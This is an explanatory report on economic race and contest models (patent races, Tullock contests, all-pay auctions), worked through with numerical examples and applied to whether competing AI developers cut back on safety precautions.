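# Patent races, contests and wasted prizes: how older economic models bear on precaution in the AI race

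## What race models are and where they came from

A race model is a mathematical account of rivals who spend money, effort or time to win a prize that goes mostly to one of them. The prize is whatever the winner gains compared with not winning, such as patent profits or the lead in a market. Economists have built such models since the late 1960s, first for inventors seeking a patent and companies seeking a monopoly, and more recently for developers of advanced AI.

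This report examines the claim that firms racing for a large prize take too little precaution, meaning they give up too little time or too few resources to lower the chance of harm. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Wioletta Dziuda of the University of Chicago applied this claim to the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or beats people across a wide range of mental work. She said that competition can push firms to skimp on safety when the first to reach AGI collects an enormous reward. The general claim can be proved under some assumptions but is false under others.

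### Two firms, two speeds

Suppose two firms are developing the same product. The first to finish gets a prize worth 100 and the other gets nothing, an assumption called winner-take-all. Each firm chooses to be careful or fast without knowing the other's choice. If both choose the same speed, each wins half the time, but a fast firm beats a careful one 80 percent of the time. Each firm that goes fast also adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that wipes out the prize, whoever would have won it.

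The average payoffs look like this, with firm A's number first:

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 50, 50 | 16, 64 |
| A fast | 64, 16 | 30, 30 |

(The 64 is an 80 percent chance of winning, times an 80 percent chance of no disaster, times 100.)

If B is careful, A gets 64 by going fast and 50 by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 30 by going fast and 16 by being careful. A therefore does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both go fast and get 30 each, when they could have had 50 each by both being careful. Both going fast is the *equilibrium*, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its own choice alone. Both being careful is the *joint optimum*, the pair of choices with the highest combined payoff. The total is 100 when both are careful, 80 when one goes fast and 60 when both do.

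The gap between the two comes from externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on others. When A alone switches to fast, B loses 34, and A has no reason to count that loss. Of the 34, 4 comes from the danger and 30 from winning chances that move from B to A. The danger causes a total loss of 20, of which A bears 16, but A still goes fast because it takes 30 from B.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three AI labs and separates the same two forces. Racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, while labs under a common rule would take 69 months. The contest for the prize explains 65 percent of the resulting gap in catastrophe risk if full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and 44 percent if it carries a 25 percent chance.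 Each share is an average over the two orders in which the forces can be removed. The shares partly follow from the model's set-up, because Gan adjusted how much arriving early improves a lab's odds until racing labs put half their computing power into research.

The example so far counts only the firms' payoffs. The *social optimum* is the set of choices that is best for everyone, including customers and bystanders, and it may involve more or less speed than the firms choose. Suppose customers gain 30 for each firm that goes fast, because the product arrives sooner. The total is then 100 if both firms are careful, 110 if one goes fast and 120 if both do, so the race is best for society even though it hurts the firms. If bystanders also lose 500 in a disaster, the totals become 100, 10 and minus 80, so the race is the worst outcome for society. The firms behave the same way in both cases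 because these gains and losses fall on others.

The game in the table is a Prisoner's Dilemma. People often call the AI race one too, though the LessWrong post *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes this. A small change in the numbers shows why the label matters. If the chance of disaster rises to 40 percent when one firm goes fast and 60 percent when both do, going fast against a careful rival brings 48, less than the 50 from staying careful. Against a fast rival, going fast still brings more, 20 compared with 12. There are now two equilibria, one with both firms careful and one with both fast, and each firm would choose to be careful if it could count on the other to do the same.

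Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find this switch in a much richer model. When risk is low relative to the profits from further development, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops, so the problem becomes one of coordination. The paper opens with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and answered, "I think so." His answer fits both games, since in both the firms would rather all be careful than all be fast. We can't infer from it what a lab would do if it were sure that the others had stopped and it could keep going.

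Models that include time also use *discounting*, which means counting money as worth less the later it arrives. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, 110 next year is worth 100 today. Discounting gives even a firm with no rivals a reason to hurry, so haste alone does not prove that competition caused it.

### From patents to AI

Barzel's *Optimal timing of innovations* (1968) argued that competition can bring inventions too early. Haddock's *First Possession versus Optimal Timing* (1986) restated the argument using an example about farmland. A farmer's labor and equipment earn 200 a year in the East. On an empty plot in the West, they would earn 200 in year 0, and this figure rises by 10 every year. The best plan is to move in year 0. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the extra earnings over staying in the East are worth 1,100 in that year.

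But the plot goes to whoever settles it first. Moving a year early costs only 10 and secures everything that follows, so somebody will do it, and somebody else will then move two years early. A claim made five years early is still worth 550 on the day of arrival. Farmers stop trying to arrive earlier at ten years, when the plot yields 100 instead of 200 and the losses of the first decade exactly cancel all the later gains. By then competition has eliminated the entire surplus, even though every farmer acted sensibly.

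Barzel's point is the same, with a patent in place of the plot. An inventor who already owned the right to the invention would wait for the market to grow, but one who must invent first to get the right cannot wait. Haddock adds that people rush less for a right that expires than for a permanent one, because a smaller prize justifies smaller losses in getting it.

Even in the founding paper, the result that racing makes firms go too fast was conditional. Abramowicz (2005), in *Patent Auctions*, recounts that Barzel assumed the inventor captures the full social benefit of the invention, and that Barzel himself called this assumption "quite strong". Usually some of the benefit goes to people who never pay for it, which pushes firms toward inventing too late. Barzel could not say which effect would be larger. Abramowicz thinks the uncaptured benefits are generally significant, so that delay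 is the more likely problem for ordinary inventions.

A year before Barzel, Gordon Tullock had approached the waste of competition differently in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967, reprinted in 2008). Economists who measured the harm from monopolies and tariffs kept finding that it was very small, in part because they treated the money that passes from customers to a monopolist as a transfer rather than a loss. Tullock argued that people spend real resources to get such transfers. Tollison (2012), in *The economic theory of rent seeking*, says that transfers become social costs once people use up resources to capture them. In the two-firm example, whatever the firms might spend to bring about the transfer of 30 from B to A is a social cost.

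Two families of models grew from these beginnings. In a *patent race*, spending raises a firm's chance of making a discovery first, so the date of discovery depends on every firm's effort. Loury, Lee and Wilde, Dasgupta and Stiglitz, and Reinganum published papers on patent races between 1979 and 1982. In a *contest*, rivals spend resources they cannot recover to raise their chance of winning. Tullock published a formula in 1980 that gives each rival's chance of winning based on all the rivals' efforts.

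The rivals in these older models choose how much to spend or how fast to go, but not how careful to be. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, distinguish their model from the patent-race papers, one of which Fudenberg co-wrote in 1983, because research in their model creates a risk of disaster that all the firms share. In the older models, firms that race too hard waste money or arrive too soon, but they don't hurt anyone.

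The claim that competition makes firms cut precaution needs a further assumption, that speed and safety draw on the same resources. A firm that can buy speed with extra cash may do so without taking anything from its safety team. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), the working paper behind Dziuda's remark, makes the assumption explicitly. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts more of it toward speed.

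The first AI race model already included such a trade-off. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013; journal version 2016) modelled teams that give up safety to finish sooner. Their short reference list contains works on AI risk but no patent-race or contest papers, so the trade-off entered the AI literature without the older economics. The economists writing in 2026 have combined the two literatures, and some find a race to the bottom only under certain conditions. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find one when moving first brings an advantage, but they also find that firms may wait too long, hoping to learn from their rivals' experiments.

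| Year | Work | What the rivals choose | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Tullock on transfers | Spending to capture a transfer | Wasted resources |
| 1968 | Barzel | Date of innovation | Innovation before its time |
| 1979–82 | Patent-race papers | Research spending | Too much spending, too early a discovery |
| 1980 | Tullock's contest formula | Effort | The fight uses up the prize |
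| 2013 (journal 2016) | Armstrong and colleagues | Level of safety | The winner's AI causes a disaster |
| 2026 | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Split between speed and safety | Disaster for all |
| 2026 | Choi and colleagues | When to deploy | Deployment too early, or too little entry |
| 2026 | Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | When to stop for good | Disaster for all |
| 2026 | Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Speed at every moment | Disaster for all |
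| 2026 | Gan | Share of computing power for research | Disaster for all |

### Questions to put to any race model

The first version of the two-firm example, with a 20 percent chance of disaster for each fast firm, is simple enough to show how much the result depends on each assumption.

1. What is the prize? Doubling it to 200 doubles every number in the table and changes nobody's choice. A large prize makes firms reckless only if it is large compared with something else, such as the cost of racing or what a firm already owns.

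2. How is the winner picked? Going fast pays only if a fast firm beats a careful one more than 62.5 percent of the time. Below that, both firms are careful with no agreement and no regulator. Economists call this property decisiveness: how strongly a small lead in effort or time raises the chance of winning.

3. What do losers get? Suppose each firm, win or lose, also has a business that a disaster would destroy. Once that business is worth more than 70, being careful is the better choice whatever the rival does.

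4. Who bears the harm? The bystanders' loss of 500 had no effect on the firms, and would have had none at 5 million, unless somebody could make the firms pay. Harm to the firms themselves does not always restrain them either. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms in a crowded enough market race for AGI even when reaching it has negative expected value. As Dziuda explained to UChicago News, a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

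5. What can rivals see? The firms in the table move blind. If B could see A speed up, and match it before either had gained anything, A would be choosing between 50 and 30, and the temptation of 64 would be gone.

6. What is the benchmark? A model that finds firms going "too fast" may mean too fast for the firms or too fast for everyone. Gan's common rule maximizes the labs' joint payoff and leaves out customers and any losses beyond the labs' own stakes. Choi and colleagues likewise measure the distortions of competition against joint profit. A finding of that kind shows that the firms would gain from a binding agreement to slow down. Whether the public would gain too depends on what customers lose by waiting and what bystanders stand to lose in a disaster.

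## Working out how fast rivals will go: the patent race

The firms in the two-speed example could only be careful or fast. A patent-race model lets each firm choose any amount of spending, and solving the model gives that spending and the average date of discovery. Later papers adapted the version that Loury built in *Market Structure And Innovation* (1979).

### Loury's race, step by step

Each firm pays a sum at the start and then waits. The sum determines the firm's *discovery rate*, which is its chance per unit of time of making the discovery if it has not already done so. In the example used here, each unit of spending adds 0.01 a year to the rate, so a firm that spends 25 has a rate of 0.25. Its average wait is 1 divided by 0.25, or four years, but the actual wait is random. The firm might succeed in the first week, and it has an 8 percent chance of still trying after ten years.

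If firms' discovery times are independent, their rates add. Two firms with rates of 0.25 a year each have a combined rate of 0.5, so the first discovery comes after two years on average. Each firm's chance of being first is its share of the combined rate, which here is one half. If every firm were waiting for the same missing idea, a second firm would bring the discovery forward by less.

The winner gets a prize worth 100 on the day of the discovery, and the losers get nothing. The interest rate is 5 percent. If the combined rate is H and the interest rate is r, discounting reduces the prize's average value at the start to H / (H + r) of the full amount. With H at 0.5, that is 91 percent. Multiplying by the firm's chance of winning, which is its own rate h divided by H, and subtracting its spending x gives

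expected payoff = prize × h / (H + r) − x

Two firms that spend 25 each therefore expect 100 × 0.25 / 0.55 − 25, or about 20.5 apiece.

A firm should keep adding money until one more unit of spending raises its expected winnings by exactly one unit. This is the first-order condition. If a stands for the rivals' combined rate and h′ for the extra rate that one more unit buys, the condition is

prize × h′ × (a + r) / (H + r)² = 1

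In the example, prize × h′ is 100 × 0.01 = 1, so the condition simplifies to a + r = (H + r)². With two equal firms, this becomes h + 0.05 = (2h + 0.05)², so each firm has a rate of 0.248 and spends 24.8.

Firms that planned together would ignore any gain one of them made at another's expense. The variable a then drops out, leaving r = (H + r)². The joint optimum is therefore a combined rate of 0.174 and combined spending of 17.

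| Rivals | Each spends | Total spending | Average wait (years) | Combined net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (joint optimum) | 17 | 17 | 5.8 | 60 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 2.0 | 41 |
| 4 | 18 | 72 | 1.4 | 22 |
| 10 | 9 | 86 | 1.2 | 9 |
| Unlimited | almost 0 | 95 | 1.1 | 0 |

A single firm reaches the joint optimum because the example has no diminishing returns, so the number of laboratories sharing the work makes no difference.

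### Why the firms overspend

Two rivals spend 32 more than the joint optimum, but the earlier date raises the value of the prize by only 13, from 78 to 91.

They do it because most of the return on a firm's extra spending comes at its rival's expense. Suppose the two firms start at the joint optimum, each spending 8.7. If firm A spends one more unit, its expected winnings rise by 2.74. Of this, 1 comes from the earlier discovery and 1.74 comes out of B's expected winnings, so the pair together only breaks even on the extra unit. The same mechanism was at work in the two-speed example, where a firm went fast because it could take 30 from the other.

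Loury proved that as the number of rivals grows, each firm spends less but the discovery comes sooner. The second result requires a stability condition: when one firm spends a little more, the others must cut back by only a little. The table shows both effects from two firms upward. Going from one firm to two is an exception, and raises each firm's spending from 17 to 25. A lone firm can only bring the discovery forward, while a firm with a rival can also improve its odds of winning at the rival's expense. In the example, a firm spends more as its rivals spend more, until their total reaches 20. Beyond that point, the field is so crowded that an extra unit of spending improves the firm's odds too little, and it cuts back.

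These results count only the firms' own payoffs. Loury left out any benefit of the discovery beyond the prize, and that assumption matters as much here as it did for Barzel. Two rivals who spend 50 are going too fast if the discovery is worth less than about 600 to society as a whole, and too slowly if it is worth more. For four rivals, the threshold is about 1,170. Both figures assume that speed harms nobody.

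### Why too many firms enter

In the table each firm expects some profit however many rivals it has, so newcomers keep arriving until they have used up the whole prize. But a real laboratory needs some minimum spending before it can discover anything. If setting one up costs 5, on top of the spending in the table, four firms will enter, each with a net gain of about 0.5, because a fifth would leave all of them with a loss. Together the four net about 2, compared with 55 for a single firm.

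Loury's general result covers research with increasing returns at first and diminishing returns later. Firms enter until expected profit falls to zero, and by then there are more of them than is socially optimal. Each is also too small to achieve the highest discovery rate per dollar. The best number of firms is one in the example, but it can be higher, because with diminishing returns several modest laboratories achieve more than a single large one on the same budget. Too many firms enter because each newcomer counts its whole chance of winning as a gain, although much of that chance is taken from the others.

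### Paying until somebody succeeds

Loury's firms pay everything at the start and can't get any of it back if a rival succeeds the next day. That describes a specialized laboratory with no other use. It does not describe salaries or rented equipment, which a firm can stop paying for once it has lost. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, changed this one feature. Their firms pay a yearly amount x until someone makes the discovery, plus a fixed cost at the start. Leaving out the fixed cost, the payoff becomes

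expected payoff = (prize × h − x) / (H + r)

This version needs diminishing returns, since otherwise a firm that found research worthwhile would want to spend without limit. Suppose a discovery rate of 0.1 costs 1 a year, 0.2 costs 4 and 0.3 costs 9, so that doubling the rate quadruples the yearly cost. The prize is still 100 and interest is still 5 percent.

| Rivals | Each spends per year | Each firm's expected bill | Average wait (years) | Combined net gain |
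|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 14 | 5.6 | 64 |
| 2 | 12.1 | 16 | 1.4 | 61 |
| 4 | 18.6 | 10 | 0.6 | 55 |

Now each firm speeds up when rivals are added, the opposite of Loury's result. A firm that succeeds gains the prize but gives up the value of its place in the race. For a lone firm that place is worth 64, so success brings a net gain of only 36 and the firm has little reason to rush. With one rival the place is worth 30 and the net gain is 70. With three rivals the place is worth 14 and the net gain is 86. These larger gains justify a much faster pace. Loury's model lacks this effect because finishing early saves no money.

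The last two rows also show why people can disagree about whether competition makes each firm "spend more". With four rivals instead of two, each firm spends half as much again per year, but its expected total spending falls from 16 to 10 because the race ends sooner. Claims about precaution are usually about pace, and on that measure Lee and Wilde's version better supports the worry that every new rival makes the others hurry. In Loury's version, a third or fourth rival makes each firm do less, even though the discovery comes sooner.

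Lee and Wilde reversed Loury's conclusions about individual spending and about firms ending up too small. His findings that firms spend more than is jointly optimal and that too many enter did not depend on how firms pay. The second example also shows overspending. Under a common plan, four laboratories would each spend 1 a year, wait two and a half years and net 80 together. When they race, they wait seven months and net 55 together.

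Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, judged Lee and Wilde's model more realistic because firms can and would stop once a rival has the patent. That is persuasive for the cost of ordinary research staff, but less so for a project whose main expense comes before the work begins. Most projects have both kinds of cost, so the effect of another rival on each firm's pace depends on the mix of the two.

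### Counting laboratories

Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, compared the speed of research, the number of laboratories and the risks firms take under different kinds of competition. In their model, competition in selling the existing product lowers innovation compared with monopoly, while competition in research raises it, possibly beyond the social optimum. More competition could therefore slow the race or speed it up, depending on whether firms compete in selling or in research.

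Even within research, the number of laboratories can be a poor measure of the pressure on them. Dasgupta and Stiglitz also analyzed a race that Reinganum (1989), in *The Timing Of Innovation*, likens to an auction in which a higher bid means an earlier invention. Suppose that spending 50 brings the discovery after exactly two years, and spending 100 brings it after exactly one. The highest bidder wins for certain, and a firm that loses the bidding pays nothing. A lone laboratory that bid 17, the joint optimum of the earlier example, would lose to an outsider who bid 18. To be safe it has to bid about 95, so that nobody can profit by bidding more. It then spends as much as the unlimited number of firms in Loury's race spend in total, and makes no profit. An observer would see only one firm and might conclude that it faced no competition.

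### Letting effort change over time

Loury's firms make a single payment, and Lee and Wilde's firms work at a constant speed. Reinganum's firms plan how hard to work at every moment until a deadline, when they give up. Reinganum's *Dynamic games of innovation* (1981) covers the case in which research findings are open to everyone, and the 1982 paper covers the case in which each firm keeps its findings private.

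Two features of the 1982 model shape its results. The prize has the same present value whenever it is won, so a firm hurries only because a rival might win it first. The cost of research rises with the square of effort, as in the second example above, and firms pay it only until someone succeeds.

In equilibrium, every firm works harder as time passes because later research costs less in present value, while the present value of the prize stays the same. The approaching deadline also lowers the value of still being in the race, so a firm gives up less by finishing.

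In the solution, more rivals make each firm work harder at every moment before the deadline, which agrees with Lee and Wilde. Most of the increase in each firm's effort comes from the first few rivals, and after that a newcomer mainly adds its own work to the total. Each firm's effort has a ceiling, which is the effort it would make if its place in the race were worth nothing. When the deadline is far away, each of two rivals works at 67 percent of that ceiling, each of four at 86 percent and each of ten at 95 percent. At the deadline, every firm works at the ceiling, however many firms there are.

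These results assume a perfect patent. If imitators can share in the reward (discussed in a later section), additional rivals may slow each firm down. The results also assume that a firm's past research does not improve its current chances of success. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg et al., 1983) identifies this assumption in Loury, Lee and Wilde, and Reinganum. Under this assumption no firm can pull ahead, so races in which one can need separate treatment.

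### Whether the incumbent or the challenger tries harder

The models so far assume identical rivals, but often one rival, the incumbent, already sells the product that the discovery would improve on or replace. Gilbert (2006) surveys the long debate over whether incumbents have more or less reason to hurry than their rivals in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*.

This line of work began with Kenneth Arrow in 1962. Suppose a monopolist earns 60 from its old product and would earn 100 from a new one. If nobody else can make the discovery, the monopolist gains only 40 from it, because the new profits replace the old ones. A newcomer with no existing product would gain the full 100. Economists call this the replacement effect, and on its own it makes incumbents slow to innovate.

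Gilbert and David Newbery reached the opposite result in 1982. In their model, a challenger can bid against the incumbent for the same patent, and whoever spends the most is certain to win. Suppose the old product would remain a serious competitor to the new one. If the challenger wins the patent, it earns 50 and the incumbent still earns 20 from the old product. If the incumbent wins, it earns 100. The challenger will pay up to 50 for the patent. The incumbent will pay up to 80, the difference between 100 and 20, so it wins. The incumbent will pay more because a monopoly earns more than two competitors earn together, here 100 compared with 70.

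The argument can hold even when the incumbent is bad at research. *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* attributes to them the thesis that a monopolist who is inefficient at research can outspend more efficient rivals. With these numbers, the incumbent could pay up to 60 percent more than the challenger for the same result and still be better off.

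Gilbert lists several assumptions on which the result depends. One is that a successful challenger cannot sell the incumbent exclusive rights to the discovery, a point he credits to Salant. Such a sale would restore the monopoly and create an extra 30 for the two to share. If they split it evenly, a winning challenger ends up with 65 and the incumbent with 35. Winning the patent is then worth 65 to each, so the incumbent loses its advantage. Another assumption is that the incumbent has no competitors in the old product. Where many identical firms already compete and the improvement is small, a newcomer may outbid any of them.

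Reinganum (1983), in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, dropped the assumption that the highest spender is certain to win. In this model, as in the other races, spending only raises the chance of an early discovery. The incumbent earns profits from the old product until someone succeeds, so it gains something from delay. If the discovery is drastic, meaning that the old product can no longer compete, the incumbent spends less than the challenger.

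The numbers above produce both rankings in the running-cost race. The old product now earns the incumbent 3 a year, which is worth 60 if it lasts forever.

| Situation | Incumbent spends per year | Challenger spends per year |
|---|---|---|
| No challenger | 1.0 | – |
| The discovery makes the old product worthless | 10.7 | 11.8 |
| The old product keeps competing with the new one | 5.7 | 3.6 |

An incumbent without a challenger moves very slowly, spending less than a third of the 3.2 a year that a lone firm with no old product would spend. A challenger changes the incumbent's behavior far more than the replacement effect does. Once a rival is likely to destroy the old profits within a year or two, the incumbent has little reason to hold back to protect them, and the two firms in the second row differ by only about 10 percent. When the old product survives, the incumbent works harder than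 the challenger even though discovery is uncertain. Gilbert reports plausible numerical examples in which it spends more than twice the challenger's rate.

The disagreement between the 1982 and 1983 papers depends largely on how far the discovery would displace the old product. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) still describes the incumbent's motive to prevent entry as strongest when the discovery is not drastic.

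Etro, in *Innovation by Leaders*, adds that the order of moves matters. If anyone may enter the race and the incumbent can commit to its research spending first, the incumbent has more incentive to invest than any outsider. Holding back would not preserve its old profits, because newcomers would make up for the missing research and the discovery would arrive just as soon.

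## Working out how much of the prize is spent: contests

A contest model leaves out when the discovery is made and shows only how much the rivals spend, whether they win or lose. Economists call the prize a *rent* when it is income beyond what is needed to keep a resource in its present use, such as monopoly profit. *Rent dissipation* is the rivals' total spending on trying to win the prize, as a share of its value.

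The answer depends on the *contest success function*, the formula that turns the rivals' efforts into their chances of winning.

### Tullock's formula

In the formula that Tullock published in 1980, a rival who spends x has

chance of winning = x^R / (the sum of all rivals' outlays, each raised to the power R)

With R = 1, this is a raffle in which each unit of money buys one ticket, so economists call it the lottery form. A firm that spends 20 against a rival's 10 wins two times in three. The exponent R measures decisiveness, or how strongly a spending advantage affects the odds of winning. With R = 2, the same firm wins 80 percent of the time, as a fast firm did against a careful one in the two-speed example.

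Suppose n identical rivals compete for a prize V, and let S stand for the sum in the formula. Each rival expects V × x^R / S − x, so its first-order condition is V × R × x^(R−1) × (S − x^R) / S² = 1. If all the rivals spend the same amount, S is n × x^R, and the condition simplifies to

each rival's spending = V × R × (n − 1) / n²

total spending = V × R × (n − 1) / n

For a prize of 100, the totals are:

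| Rivals | R = 0.5 | R = 1 | R = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 75 | formula fails |
| 10 | 45 | 90 | formula fails |

In the lottery form, going from two rivals to ten raises total spending from 50 to 90, while each rival's spending falls from 25 to 9.

### Can rivals spend more than the prize?

With two rivals and R = 3, the formula gives 75 each, or 150 for a prize of 100. Each rival would then win half the time and lose 25 on average, so it would do better to spend nothing. But if both spent nothing, either could win for certain by spending a tiny amount. The formula works only if no rival expects a loss, which requires R to be at most n/(n − 1). That limit is 2 for two rivals, 1.5 for three and 1.11 for ten. Above it, some rivals may drop out. With three rivals and R = 2, for instance, in one equilibrium two spend 50 each and the third spends nothing.

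Tullock devoted much of the 1980 paper to cases above the limit, and later work repeatedly returned to the idea that rivals might spend more than the prize. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, showed that on average they do not. Above the limit, no pair of fixed outlays is an equilibrium, so the rivals use *mixed strategies*. Each picks its outlay at random, with probabilities set so that neither can do better by changing its strategy.

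A rival can always spend nothing, so in equilibrium none expects a loss. The rivals' expected payoffs add up to the prize minus their average total spending, so that spending cannot exceed the prize. This argument works for any formula in which the chances of winning add up to one. For Tullock's formula with two rivals and R above 2, Baye and colleagues also proved that spending comes close to this limit. If the prize is 100 and rivals spend in whole units, they together spend at least 98 on average in any equilibrium where both follow the same strategy.

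In a particular contest, however, the rivals may well spend more in total than the prize is worth. Baye, de Vries and Kovenock (1997), in *The Incidence of Overdissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests*, calculated that when the highest spender is certain to win, this happens exactly half the time with two rivals, falling to about 44 percent as the number of rivals grows. Many such contests would therefore show overspending even if no rival had made a mistake.

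Tullock still considered the puzzles about spending unsolved in 2001, when he and Lockard wrote in *Efficient Rent-Seeking* that they believed a logical solution existed but did not know what it was. The 1994 proof also assumes that rivals correctly anticipate the competition they face. If they misjudge it, they can overspend even on average. *Free entry and efficient rent seeking*, by Higgins, Shughart and Tollison, cites the economist Frank Knight's example of the California gold rush, where people invested too much because nobody could tell how many others would stake claims.

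If free entry lets rivals keep joining until nobody expects a profit, total spending equals the prize. The formula implies that this happens at R/(R − 1) rivals, which is five if R is 1.25 and three if R is 1.5. If R is 1 or below, every rival still expects some profit however many there are, so entry never stops. Higgins and colleagues note that the zero-profit result makes sense only for R between 1 and 2.

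### When the highest spender wins for certain

As R grows without limit, even the smallest lead in spending becomes decisive. The contest is then an *all-pay auction*, in which the highest spender wins and the losers pay too. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, solved it for identical rivals. The rivals cannot settle on fixed outlays in equilibrium, because a sure loser would spend nothing and a sure winner would cut back until it was barely ahead.

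Suppose two rivals, A and B, compete for a prize of 100, and each picks an amount to spend between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. If B does this and A spends 30, A wins 30 percent of the time and gets back 30 on average, which is what it spent. The same is true of any other amount up to 100, so A cannot do better than choosing at random. Each spends 50 on average, so on average the two together use up the whole prize.

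Hillman and Samet proved that this average total stays the same for any number of rivals from two upward. With ten rivals, each spends 10 on average, but the amounts vary widely, and a given rival spends less than 1 about 60 percent of the time. The number of rivals therefore greatly affects total spending in the lottery form but has no effect on the average total here.

This result changes if a rival must spend at least 20 to take part. With two rivals, each stays out 20 percent of the time, and average total spending falls to 96. As the number of rivals grows, the total falls further, towards 80, because each rival becomes less likely to enter and the chance that nobody enters rises. Rivals who dislike risk also spend less than the prize on average.

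### When only the gap counts

In Tullock's formula, chances depend on the ratio of the outlays. Spending 110 against 100 brings only a small advantage, but spending 10 against nothing brings certain victory. The *logit* form makes the difference count instead. If two rivals spend x and y, the first has

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − y)))

where e is about 2.718 and k measures how strongly the gap affects the outcome. Here is how often the bigger spender wins under each form:

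| Form | 20 against 10 | 110 against 100 | 10 against 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tullock, R = 1 | 67% | 52% | 100% |
| Tullock, R = 2 | 80% | 55% | 100% |
| Logit, k = 0.03 | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| All-pay auction | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Under the logit form, the rivals in a contest may spend nothing. Suppose k is 0.03 and the prize is 100. When the rivals are level, one more unit of spending raises a rival's chance of winning by 0.75 percentage points. That gain is worth 0.75, less than the 1 it costs. A rival who is already ahead gains even less from another unit. So both spend nothing, and each wins half the time.

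Once the prize exceeds about 133, a rival gains by pulling ahead, and no pair of fixed outlays is an equilibrium. A Tullock contest has no such threshold, because the rivals spend the same share of the prize however small the prize is. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013) say in *Contest functions* that economists use the logit form less than Tullock's because several well-specified logit models have no equilibrium in fixed outlays.

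### Choosing between the forms

Economists often pick Tullock's formula for convenience, but it also has a principled justification. *Contest success functions* (Skaperdas 1996) derives the common forms from axioms, which are general conditions that a formula should satisfy. The main axiom, independence from irrelevant alternatives, requires that the odds between two rivals depend only on those two rivals' efforts. Together with equal treatment of equal efforts, it leads to formulas that give each rival a score based on its own effort and divide that score by the sum of everyone's scores.

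One further axiom then determines the form. Requiring the chances to stay the same when everybody's effort is multiplied by the same number gives Tullock's formula, while requiring them to stay the same when the same amount is added to everybody's effort gives the logit form. In *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions*, Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2016) start from a different axiom about pairs of rivals and obtain formulas that depend on differences but can still be unaffected by multiplying everybody's effort by the same number.

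The axioms make a modeller's assumptions explicit, but a real contest may not satisfy them. The independence axiom is doubtful when rivals' methods overlap. Suppose laboratories A and B try different methods, and a newcomer copies A's. The newcomer will take a larger share of A's wins than of B's, so the odds between A and B will shift even though neither has changed its effort.

How luck enters the contest can also guide the choice of model. Jia and colleagues review derivations in which the rival with the best performance wins, and performance combines effort and luck. If luck multiplies effort and follows a particular probability distribution, the result is Tullock's formula. The less luck matters, the higher R is. If luck adds to effort, the result can be the logit form, and a rival who makes no effort may still win. That seems reasonable when a judge compares finished products of varying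 quality, but less so for a discovery that nobody can make without doing research. The all-pay auction fits contests where luck plays almost no part. Hillman and Samet apply it to lobbying for a prize that goes entirely to the biggest spender, and not to politics in which the government compromises between competing groups.

### Unequal rivals

So far the rivals have been identical. Corchón's survey *The theory of contests* opens with two political parties that buy advertising and may value office differently. Suppose winning is worth 100 to A and 50 to B, and they compete under the lottery form. If A spends x and B spends y, their first-order conditions are

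100 × y = (x + y)² and 50 × x = (x + y)²

A therefore spends twice as much as B, 22 compared with 11, for a total of 33. If winning were worth 75 to each, which keeps the average the same, they would spend 37.5 between them.

In the all-pay auction, B will never spend more than 50, so A doesn't need to either. A picks an amount between 0 and 50 at random and spends 25 on average. B stays out half the time and otherwise picks from the same range, and so spends 12.5 on average. Kirkegaard (2010), in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, gives the general formulas. If the prize is worth v1 to the stronger rival and v2 to the weaker, the stronger spends v2/2 on average and the weaker spends v2²/(2 × v1). Here A and B together spend 37.5 on average, compared with 75 if both valued winning at 75.

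Making one rival keener can reduce total spending. If both start with a prize of 50 and A's rises to 100, total spending in the lottery form rises from 25 to 33. In the all-pay auction it falls from 50 to 37.5, because A spends no more than before and B often gives up. Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, used this discouragement to explain why few groups lobby for political favors and why they spend so little compared with what the favors are worth. The effect can occur even when the highest spender is not certain to win. Kirkegaard cites a proof by Alcalde and Dahm that under Tullock's formula, whenever R is 2 or more, there is an equilibrium with the same average spending as in the all-pay auction.

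The same calculation covers differences in ability. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, point out that a rival with higher costs behaves like one with a smaller prize. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to both, but B must pay twice as much for the same effort. In the all-pay form, their efforts are again 25 and 12.5, but B's effort now costs 25, so they spend 50 in total. In the lottery form they spend 44. Both totals are still below the 100 and 50 that equal rivals would spend, but unequal costs save less than unequal prizes do.

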